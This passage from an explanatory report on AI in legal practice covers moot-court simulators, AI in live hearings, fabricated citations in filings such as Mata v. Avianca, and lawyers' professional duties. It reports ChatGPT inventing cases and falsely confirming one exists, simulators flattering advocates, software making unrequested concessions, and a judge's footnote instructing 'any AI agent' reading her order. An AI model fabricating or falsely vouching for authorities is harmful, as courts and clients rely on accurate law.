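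The 60 percent figure doesn't reflect how many of the 27 questions were about issues that no justice raised, though an advocate would have to prepare for all of them. The scoring also relied on gpt-oss-120b to identify which issues the questions covered, and the same model powered the top-scoring simulator. Human judges ranked that simulator's questions near the bottom and noticed that it often confused which side the advocate was on.

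The simulators asked a narrower range of questions than the justices did, mostly about the meaning of statutes and the consequences of a ruling. In a later summary in *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues write that the simulators almost never posed hypotheticals, although the paper records some. A good hypothetical is difficult to write because the judge has to work out where the advocate's rule draws its line, then invent facts that fall just on the wrong side of it.

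The most serious failure was again sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some of the advocates' answers so that they broke courtroom etiquette, provoked the justice with political talking points, or abandoned the client and argued for the other side. Even the best simulators objected to fewer than 40 percent of the breaches of etiquette and fewer than 10 percent of the provocations and changes of side. Yet their questions were, on average, more combative than those of the real justices. The better simulators also caught more than 80 percent of the errors in seven of ten categories of bad logic, such as confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one. They seem to have examined the individual steps of an argument closely while losing track of which side the advocate was supposed to represent.

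The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. An advocate can test a newer simulator by conceding the whole case during a practice session and checking whether any of the simulated judges' questions address the concession.

### Neal Katyal and the tariff case

The best-known account of preparing this way comes from Neal Katyal, who once represented the federal government in the Supreme Court as acting solicitor general. In November 2025 he argued for small businesses challenging President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, and the Court struck the tariffs down 6–3. In a TED talk released the following May, he credited three human coaches and an AI system he had built with Harvey, the company behind the Legal Agent Benchmark. He said he had trained the system on 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions.

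Katyal showed the AI's predictions beside the transcript and called one, a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett about licence fees, "almost verbatim". He told Lat (*Supremely Cringe*, 2026) that he had no financial relationship with Harvey and paid for the product like other customers. Bloomberg Law's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reports that lawyers objected mainly to how much credit he took for a win that involved several law firms and dozens of supporting briefs.

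Greil (2026), a law professor at the University of Texas who has built a rival tool, asks what the system did. Katyal has not said how many questions it predicted or how many of those the justices asked, and a few striking matches prove little if the list was long. The licence question was also easy to foresee. Katyal says the prediction came a month before the argument. By then, the government's brief and the ruling under appeal had both discussed an earlier Supreme Court decision on licence fees for imported oil. Several justices raised the subject at the hearing, where forms of the word "license" were used more than a hundred times.

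Greil also questions the word "trained". He estimates the justices' questions and opinions at about 120 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. The system may have used retrieval to find similar past questions, but finding examples does not show how often a justice raises a concern. Harvey could instead have fine-tuned the model on thousands of past exchanges, which would be more impressive but would make the predictions harder to explain. It is unclear from Katyal's talk which method Harvey used.

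An advocate who predicts a question must also answer it well. Josh Blackman, a law professor who attended the argument, writes in Reason's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk* that Katyal "bobbled" the licence question, asking Barrett to repeat it and then backtracking. When Justice Neil Gorsuch asked about Congress's power over trade with Native American tribes, Katyal said he did not know that he had a position.

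Katyal says he would have lost if he had only repeated Harvey's output. He believes he won by connecting with the justices, and he describes looking at Barrett to understand her worry when she asked something Harvey had not predicted. Unikowsky thinks this kind of connection should not count, because a ruling binds people who were never in the room and he sees no reason their rights should depend on rapport between a lawyer and a judge. Neither can show that rapport changes votes. Mitu Gulati, a law professor who defended the value of Katyal's predictions, told Bloomberg Law that it was hard to imagine the argument had changed any justice's vote.

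Other advocates are already rehearsing with models, including Xiao Wang, who runs the University of Virginia's Supreme Court clinic. In Law360's *Shhh, What AI?*, he says this is easier for the Supreme Court, where the same nine justices sit, than for lower courts, where the judges vary. But he says a model can still give lower-court lawyers, who rarely get a moot court, a way to practise. He also warns that a model's answers can be correct but superficial, so lawyers should keep asking follow-up questions.

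For a lawyer with Katyal's resources, a simulator is useful only if it finds questions that a room of experienced colleagues would miss, and no one has published evidence that it does. Many advocates don't have such colleagues to practice with. Zhang and colleagues describe how Dale Ho, a civil rights lawyer who is now a judge, prepared by arguing to a mirror and turning over index cards of questions at random to imitate interruptions. He had to think of every question himself. A simulator that raised even half of the issues the judges would raise could have added several he had missed, provided he didn't assume an answer was good just because the simulator didn't challenge it.

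## AI in live hearings: DoNotPay, a New York avatar and Huffman v. US Steel

Advocates can rehearse with an AI model without anyone's permission, but the three best-known attempts to bring one into a hearing went badly. One never reached a courtroom, and the other two annoyed the judges. The replay of *Williams v. Reed* tried to test how well AI answers a judge. These attempts didn't test that, but they showed what courts object to.

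### An earpiece for a speeding ticket

In January 2023 DoNotPay, a company that began by helping people contest parking tickets, was about to send what it called a robot lawyer to court. According to NHPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023), a person fighting a speeding ticket in California would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing. Text generators, including ChatGPT, would compose replies, and a small speaker would play them in the defendant's ear. Unikowsky recalls that the company also offered $1 million to anyone with a Supreme Court case who would wear earphones and repeat its software's output word for word.

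On 25 January the chief executive, Joshua Browder, called off the traffic case. He tweeted that "State Bar prosecutors" had threatened him and that he would probably go to jail for six months if he went ahead. (State bars license or discipline lawyers in much of the United States.) According to ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*, he would not name the bar or the official, though he said several bars were investigating the company, including California's. Browder's word is the only evidence of the threat, but the legal risk was real because unauthorized practice of law is a crime in California.

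The plan had practical problems too. Ambrogi wrote in LawNext's *A Bad Week for DoNotPay and Its Robot Lawyer* (2023) that no judge he had appeared before would sit patiently while a litigant waited for the next instruction. Relying on AI-generated answers is also risky in a traffic hearing, because the defendant is often a witness as well as his own advocate. If the judge asks how fast he was driving, the model has no information about his speed, so any figure it gave him would be invented, and he might repeat it under oath.

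In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, charged that DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and without hiring lawyers to check its legal features. The case settled in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges, but had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

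The order still lets DoNotPay sell legal software. The company may advertise the software as equal to a lawyer if it has proof from tests that qualified people have run and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession accepts. Unikowsky's replay, which he graded himself, would probably not meet that standard. Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, wrote that customers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective court filings, but the case settled, so no court tested his claim. No one ruled on whether the earpiece would have been lawful, either.

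### A video in a New York appeal

On 26 March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, appeared before an appeals court in Manhattan with permission to play a video. A man on screen greeted the judges in the traditional way, and Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether he was counsel in the case. Dewald replied that he had generated the man, who was not real. Manzanet-Daniels had the video switched off, told Dewald "I don't appreciate being misled", and let him continue by speaking for himself.

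Dewald told the Associated Press that he had hoped the avatar would present his argument without his usual mumbling and stumbling. He had meant to use a likeness of himself but couldn't make one in time. He later apologised to the court.

The judge said she objected because Dewald hadn't told her about the avatar. Unikowsky agrees that surprising a court with an avatar is a bad idea, but he has no doubt that this one would have argued better than Dewald did. It may well have spoken better, but it was reciting a fixed script and could not have answered a question, so letting it finish would have given the judges little more than a written brief could.

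Openness seems to make a difference. Five weeks later, at a sentencing in Arizona, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who had been shot dead in a road-rage incident, played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed his killer. The likeness introduced itself as AI, and the judge praised it. But it was delivering a family statement written by Pelkey's sister, which is much easier to accept than legal argument, and nobody needed to question the speaker.

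### Typing the judge's questions into a phone

Darren Huffman sued US Steel, his former employer, alleging that it failed to accommodate his disability and retaliated against him. His lawyer, Tom Applewhite, appeared at a hearing before Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in East St. Louis, Illinois. Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) dates the hearing to 12 November 2026.

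Wilkins (2026), in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, quotes Rosenstengel's order of 30 November at length. Early in the hearing, Applewhite asked for a moment before answering, explaining that he was writing notes into a "system" that "pulls up my record for me". Rosenstengel agreed because she wanted an accurate answer. He then argued largely by reading from the device in front of him, and did the same for each later question. The wait was sometimes 20 to 30 seconds, according to Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026). When she asked if he was using AI, he said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on as before, and she did not pursue the matter further until she wrote her order.

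IT之家's Chinese-language report *美国一律师打官司照着AI回答内容辩护，气得法官修改法庭准则* (2026) gives his answer to her in court. He said he had prepared to address her by working carefully the night before to make sure the system drew accurately on his records, and that he would be very limited without it. He later told Reuters that the system was closed off from the internet, drew on ten years of his case records, and helped employees take on companies. Davis reports that he maintained he had used it responsibly.

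Rosenstengel objected that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent on [the system] to address the Court", and that she saw no sign of him checking the output or asking himself whether an argument served his client. She did not say that any of his answers were wrong. His preparation the night before doesn't meet her objection. It may have ensured that the system had the right documents, but he couldn't use it to check whether a reply written during the hearing was good for Huffman. He read the replies out as they arrived, so he saw each argument only moments before the judge heard it.

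She also wrote that relying on AI undermines the live exchange that oral argument is meant to provide, and that no chatbot holds a law licence. But she called Applewhite capable and did not sanction him. She dismissed Huffman's case for reasons she said were unrelated to the AI, so the loss is not evidence that the system argued badly.

### What the new ban covers

Rosenstengel then changed her courtroom guidelines. Under the new text, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026), neither lawyers nor self-represented litigants may "use AI when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". The rule applies only in her courtroom. They may still use AI to prepare documents, but they are responsible for whatever they submit. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy for state courts similarly expects lawyers to verify AI output, though it does not require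 them to disclose that they used AI, according to EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026).

The rule is short, and some of its words are as open-textured as Hart's "vehicle". A lawyer who has AI write a script the night before, checks it and reads it out seems to comply, which is sensible because the lawyer had time to find the mistakes. The phrase "during trial" is harder to apply. Read literally, it covers an assistant who uses AI to find a page of testimony while a witness is speaking, even though Rosenstengel herself distinguished a faster search of the record from what Applewhite did.

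A template order by Jonathan Greenberg, a federal magistrate judge in Ohio, bans AI from a case more broadly but exempts information found through legal databases such as Westlaw and ordinary search engines such as Google. Both now produce AI-written answers, so the limits of his exemption are also unclear.

Rosenstengel added a footnote addressed to "any AI agent reading this order". If a user seems to want legal analysis during a hearing, she asks the system to warn them that courts generally frown on this and to refer them to the local rules, the ethics rules and the judge. In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that it isn't clear whether such a note will affect any program. If Applewhite's system was offline, as he says, the footnote would not have reached it. Developers also train models not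 to automatically follow commands found in documents, because attackers hide them there.

### Unikowsky's case for permission

Unikowsky wants courts to let lawyers and litigants choose between having AI argue the whole case and having it advise them as they argue. He expects the first users to be people with weak lawyers or none, and this is his most persuasive point. The tenant with the mouldy flat, for example, would otherwise have to argue against the council's barrister herself, however nervous she was.

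He also expects AI to narrow the gap between advocates. In a hypothetical example, one advocate rates 7 out of 10 and the other 4. If AI brings both up to 8, the judge is more likely to decide on the law and less likely to be swayed by the better performer. Applewhite makes much the same argument for employees. The only such narrowing reported so far comes from the Minnesota trial, where students who revised with AI tended to improve weak drafts but often made strong ones worse, though some of that was probably chance. A company like US Steel can also pay people to check its model's output, so the side with more money might still have an advantage.

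He argues from autonomy that courts already let people choose how to defend themselves, even badly. They are reluctant to disqualify a chosen lawyer, and American criminal defendants have a constitutional right to represent themselves. But courts don't let just anyone argue for a litigant. In England, a self-represented litigant may usually bring a "McKenzie friend", a lay helper who can take notes and quietly give advice but may not address the judge without permission. By analogy, the tenant would have a reasonable claim to use a model for quiet advice, but a much weaker claim to have it address the judge. The judge can see a human helper, though, and can send away one who causes trouble.

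Finally, Unikowsky thinks the risk is low because lawyers mostly agree that written briefs matter more than oral argument. This weakens his first point, because better oral argument seldom helps if oral argument seldom changes the result. The point about briefs also applies mainly to appeals, since what people say at a trial or a county court possession hearing can decide the case.

### Checking, candour and concessions

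The main objection is that nobody can check the model's answer in time. A 150-word reply takes more than half a minute just to read silently, and confirming a claim about the record takes longer. Human advocates' answers also go unchecked, and some are wrong, but a prepared advocate has read the papers and often knows which parts of her answer are shaky, while someone reading from a screen may not. The choice should ultimately depend on which makes more serious errors, a nervous person or a model whose answers a person reads aloud, but nobody has measured this.

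The objection is much weaker when lawyers use AI to look things up. Unikowsky points out that computers have a decisive advantage at tasks such as finding a fact in the record. If a tool returns the page with the sentence highlighted, a lawyer can confirm it at a glance. A rule that allowed this but banned arguments composed by AI would fit Rosenstengel's reasons better than the one she wrote, though a judge would struggle to tell the two uses apart from the bench.

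A lawyer's duty of candour requires her to disclose damaging precedents, avoid misleading the court and correct false statements, and she can lose her licence if she breaches it. A model has no licence, and nobody can discipline it. Unikowsky suggests that courts could require a human to attend alongside the model, much as some require out-of-state lawyers to appear with a local one. That would give the court someone to hold responsible, but a lawyer who is just reading along may not notice a false statement soon enough to correct it. The objection is weaker for self-represented litigants. They may not lie to the court either, but they generally have no professional duty to volunteer a damaging precedent, so using a model wouldn't remove a safeguard that their hearings have now.

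Concessions cause the most trouble, because they bind the client. Unikowsky could safely make one in *Williams* because he knew which ground his clients didn't need. Software can also make concessions without consulting the client. Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal who tested DoNotPay, told the ABA Journal that a document it produced for her offered a payment plan and set an interest rate, neither of which it had asked her about. The rate was below the legal maximum where she lives. Tewson could read the document before sending it, but a litigant repeating the software's words from an earpiece would have made the offer aloud.

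A court could deal with this by not treating anything the AI says as a concession until the litigant confirms it. The judge would have to stop and ask the tenant, for example, "Do you accept that the walls are sound?" She could answer that, but she would find it much harder to say whether she accepts that condensation alone is not disrepair, because she would need to know about *Quick* and "good condition" to understand what she was giving up.

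### A pilot for people without lawyers

In July 2025, Unikowsky proposed that a court start with a local rule allowing only self-represented litigants to use AI at oral argument. They would have to instruct the model in the prompt to cite only cases in the briefs. No court appears to have adopted the idea or to let AI argue in any other form. Rosenstengel's rule, by contrast, bars even self-represented litigants from using AI this way, although she faulted only a lawyer in her order. Her complaint that Applewhite had handed over a lawyer's core tasks does not apply to someone who has no lawyer.

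These litigants can already get a lot of help from AI before the hearing. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* discusses a self-represented Californian who used only AI tools for help and got a $55,000 judgment overturned on appeal. People retell her case because she won, so it isn't evidence of the usual result. But it suggests that a pilot should compare using AI in the hearing with using it beforehand, when there is time to check the AI's work.

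A ban is also hard to enforce. Rosenstengel noticed Applewhite because he was typing in front of her. Many hearings are held by video, and there a judge cannot tell whether a lawyer is reading notes or a chatbot's reply. Unikowsky is sure that some badly prepared lawyers already read from chatbots. A court that allowed AI but required people to disclose it would at least learn how often they use it and what goes wrong.

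The required prompt would be a weak safeguard. It would not stop a model from misdescribing a case the briefs cite, as one did when Ho and Martin gave it a false account of *Holder*. It also would not help if the briefs themselves cited nonexistent cases, as briefs written with AI often have.

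## Invented cases in court filings: Mata v. Avianca and the duties of lawyers

The best-known brief to cite nonexistent cases reached a federal court in Manhattan in March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Courts have since caught hundreds of other lawyers doing the same, including some at a leading Wall Street firm. These lawyers broke professional rules that are older than the technology. The rules make lawyers responsible for whatever they put before a court, but don't forbid them from using AI.

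### Six cases that ChatGPT made up

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss his claim because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, gives passengers only two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that time limit. Judge Kevin Castel described what happened next in his sanctions opinion, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023).

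Schwartz practised in New York's state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy stops the time limit from running. ChatGPT produced general statements in support but no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and it generated summaries of decisions that did not exist. He did not ask in any of these prompts whether the argument was correct.

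Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but had read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. Neither man withdrew the brief. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, with judges' names and docket numbers. One excerpt, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Another cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" "gibberish" and noted that LoDuca would have seen the problem if he had read the opening passages.

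Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his first affidavit, Schwartz suggested that this answer had misled him before the filings. In a later one, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. On either account, asking ChatGPT was a poor check, because a model that can invent a case can also wrongly confirm that it exists. Schwartz had already looked up "Varghese" himself, which was a better check, and couldn't find it.

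Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them send his opinion to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April, so the sanction was largely for defending the fake cases.

Other lawyers have repeated the mistake of asking a chatbot to check AI-generated work. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

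### Why warnings and resources have not been enough

English lawyers had plenty of warning. Their regulators and professional bodies began publishing guidance on ChatGPT in 2023, and one article described *Mata*. Yet in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, two senior judges in the High Court had to deal with two cases full of false citations.

Mr Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that a statute "requires" councils to provide housing during such a review, when the statute uses the word "may". When the council's solicitor asked about the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000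 each.

It is not certain that AI produced those citations. The barrister denied using it, although she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them. The High Court thought that either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges referred her to her regulator instead, partly because she was so junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault.

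The other case, *Al-Haroun*, clearly involved AI. A man claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank researched the law with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations in their papers, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge handling the case.

The High Court concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient" and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, but the errors have continued. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. One senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), it came from an AI answer that appeared during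 an internet search, so a lawyer can cite an invented case without opening a chatbot.

Inaccurate citations have come from one of the most prestigious law firms in the world as well as from Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity. On 9 April 2026 that firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US*. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the letter of 18 April in which Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge and thanked Boies Schiller Flexner, the rival firm that had spotted the mistakes.

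Sullivan & Cromwell already had AI policies and compulsory training, and it admitted that its standard review had missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors caused*. Comparing each quotation with its source would have exposed a misquoted statute, so either the review didn't include that step or someone skipped it.

In *Mata*, *Ayinde* and the Sullivan & Cromwell case, opposing lawyers pointed out the false citations. This safeguard fails if those lawyers rely on AI too. In June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI to argue it, according to *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026).

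Judges have made similar errors. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, says federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated outcomes and made-up quotations. The judges told Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025 that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT. An error in a ruling can do more harm than one in a brief, because a ruling takes effect before anyone can argue against it.

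### What 2,334 decisions can and cannot measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court papers. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of the people involved had no lawyer. When Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries on 12 October, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. In a separate Canadian search, Law360 Canada found that self-represented people were responsible in 87 of 111 decisions, or 78 percent.

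None of these figures is an error rate, meaning the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a falsehood, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. The number of decisions in the database depends on at least four things: how many people use AI, how often it misleads them, how often someone notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. For example, if a fifth of the filings with fake cases led to a decision, the database would gain 200 entries whether people made 100,000 filings with AI and 1 percent contained a fake case, or made a million and 0.1 percent did.

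For the same reason, the 59 percent doesn't show that self-represented people are more careless than lawyers. They may use AI more, or face opponents who check more closely. Charlotin notes that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and that it isn't meant to cover every fake citation. A single entry can also represent many errors, as in *Al-Haroun*.

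The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and thinks there are "not that many cases, all things considered", which is plausible given how many lawyers now use AI. But the counts for recent quarters may be incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, while only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be older decisions. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside, and searching for a case name would not reveal either fault.

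### Six duties

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, explained in its Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover the same duties and newer subjects, such as AI agents and software that records and summarises conversations.

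Under Opinion 512, competence includes a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and how it fails. Lawyers don't have to become AI experts, but they do have to keep up as the tools change. Schwartz lacked this understanding when he used ChatGPT, which generates text, in the belief that it was a search engine.

The duty to verify follows from the duty of competence, and in US federal courts also from Rule 11. Anyone who files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The ABA lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. The English High Court is stricter, at least for research, and requires lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using it to advise a client or address a court. Using a specialist product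 doesn't remove the duty. Vaquill quotes a 2026 appeal ruling against a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, in which the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

The duty of candour continues after filing, and courts often punish lawyers more severely for evading it than for the original mistake. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. Courts differ on whether lawyers must disclose AI use when nothing has gone wrong. The R Street Institute notes that a federal court district in Texas requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's state courts discourage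 such rules.

A lawyer can breach confidentiality even if the AI's answer is perfect. Suppose the lawyer for the tenant with the mouldy flat pastes her medical records into a public chatbot to ask whether the flat is fit to live in. The company behind the chatbot may keep the records or train on them. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Under guidance for English judges, only information that is already public should go into a public AI tool.

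Senior lawyers are answerable for the work they supervise. The ABA expects managers to set clear policies on AI. In *Ayinde*, the High Court referred the law centre's solicitor to his regulator because he had done too little after the council's warning, but cleared the paralegal who had followed his instructions. New York's guidelines put "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" under one heading, so a partner's responsibility for an assistant's work extends to software.

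Opinion 512 requires lawyers to charge honestly for work done with AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes prompting a model to draft a document may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting it by hand would have taken. Lawyers usually may not charge a client for learning how to use AI in general. A fixed fee can also become unreasonable if it was set for manual work that a model now does in minutes.

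### Which of these rules are binding

The ABA and the New York State Bar Association are membership bodies and cannot discipline anyone under their own guidance. The ABA also writes model rules of professional conduct, which become binding only when a state adopts them. Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) explains that nearly every state has done so in some form. Guidance still matters because a court or regulator may use it to decide what a reasonable lawyer would have done.

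| Source of the duty | Binding? |
|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Yes, in US federal civil cases |
| A state's rules of professional conduct | Yes, for lawyers who practise there |
| Codes of conduct for English barristers and solicitors | Yes |
| A judge's own order on AI | Yes, in that judge's cases |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | No |
| New York State Bar Association guidelines | No |

California has put AI-specific duties for lawyers into statute. In January 2026, its Senate passed a version of Senator Tom Umberg's SB 574 that required lawyers to keep confidential information out of public AI systems and take reasonable steps to verify AI output. It also barred them from filing any citation that the responsible lawyer had not personally read and verified. In September, Umberg's *Umberg Legislation Advances to Governor’s Desk* (2026) announced that the legislature had passed his package, including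 safeguards for AI in the legal system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed limits on AI in legal practice on 30 September, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*.

The R Street Institute argues that rules requiring lawyers to review AI-assisted work are redundant, because lawyers already have to file accurate citations. The institute is right that *Mata* needed no new law. But a duty to read every cited case is easier to apply than a duty to make a "reasonable" inquiry, because it leaves lawyers no room to argue about what was reasonable.

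### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Whether a model saves time for a lawyer who has to verify everything it writes depends partly on which errors the lawyer is looking for. Hicks, who works for the non-profit Free Law Project, separates four kinds. A free lookup can show whether a case exists, and software can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. A commercial database can show whether another court has overturned the case. A lawyer has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the argument, and has to know the client to spot a harmful concession.

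Reading the cases carefully takes the most time, but a lawyer working without AI should read them too. In an invented example, a brief normally takes 12 hours, with five spent finding the cases, four reading them and three writing. With a model, the lawyer might spend half an hour on prompts, four hours reading, an hour and a half revising and an hour searching for cases the model missed. This would take seven hours, saving five. Skipping the reading and the extra search would appear to save ten hours, but half of that saving would come from neglecting the lawyer's duties. A model that cites many irrelevant cases could also eliminate the saving.

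Measurements of the time AI saves may be too high. The Minnesota and Michigan students who worked faster with AI still submitted some hallucinations, and checking their work fully would have taken them longer.

The objection is strongest for omissions, such as a draft for the tenant that leaves out *Welsh*, because reading the cases a draft cites doesn't reveal the ones it lacks. To rule out such a gap in an unfamiliar field, the tenant's lawyer would have to repeat much of the research the model was supposed to save her. A housing specialist would notice the gap at once, so the lawyers who can most easily check AI's work often need its help least.

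## Garfield Law: an AI-based law firm licensed in England

Garfield Law is an English firm that recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software prepares the whole case, and a solicitor is accountable for it. Many people with small claims have no lawyer to check an AI's work, because the lawyer's bill could exceed whatever they won. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, calls Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised to provide regulated legal services. The SRA licensed the firm on 14 March 2025, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, and announced the licence on 6 May, according to the law firm Dechert.

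Philip Young, a commercial litigator from the City of London, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Young traces the idea to his brother-in-law, a plumber whose customers sometimes didn't pay because they knew he had no time to chase them. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) notes that many law firms already used AI to draft work that a lawyer then signed off, and that some sold AI tools directly to clients. Garfield is unusual because it offers no conventional service alongside the software.

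### From an invoice to a trial bundle

In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young describes the system as a hybrid of AI and an expert system, modelled on the rules of the civil courts. This suggests that hand-written rules determine the next step, much as they did in the British Nationality Act program, while a language model reads and drafts the documents.

The table shows how a claim moves through the system. The last column is based on Young's account in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, from autumn 2025, when a solicitor, then Young himself, checked each document before it went out.

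| Step | What the software does | What the client does | What the solicitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Reads the invoice and any contract, checks that the claim is in time, works out interest, looks up whether the debtor is solvent | Uploads the papers and explains the debt | Has no document to check yet |
| Demand letter | Drafts a polite reminder or a formal warning of court action, then assesses any reply | Checks the facts and approves the letter | Checks the letter before it goes |
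| Claim form | Drafts the form and the details of the claim, then files them electronically | Approves and pays | Checks both before filing |
| Reply to a defence | Analyses the defence and any counterclaim, drafts a response | Supplies missing facts and approves the response | Checks the response, the most time-consuming part of the job |
| Trial papers | Drafts witness statements and an outline of the argument, assembles the bundle of documents | Approves each document | Checks the papers before they go to the court |

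If the debtor pays after receiving the claim form, the matter ends. If the debtor ignores it, Garfield helps the client apply for a default judgment. If the debtor admits the debt but wants more time, Garfield helps the client respond. The reminder costs £2 and the formal letter £7.50 plus tax. Young says in *Introducing Garfield AI*, on his podcast Litigating AI, that the firm takes no share of the debt and tries to keep its fee for each stage within what the court lets a successful claimant recover from the debtor.

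### Why small debts suit automation

Long calls small debt claims a series of "relatively closed problem spaces". The court's rules fix the order of the steps, and each step begins and ends with a familiar kind of document. An ordinary unpaid invoice seldom raises a disputed point of law. The questions are usually whether the parties agreed a price, the creditor did the work and the debtor has paid.

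Most claims never reach the harder steps. Young says that formal letters lead to payment or some other resolution about 70 to 80 percent of the time, and that official statistics show debtors defend only about 2 to 5 percent of cases. A program that could only write a correct letter would therefore still help most of its users. One Garfield user recovered about £7,000 after spending four minutes on the platform.

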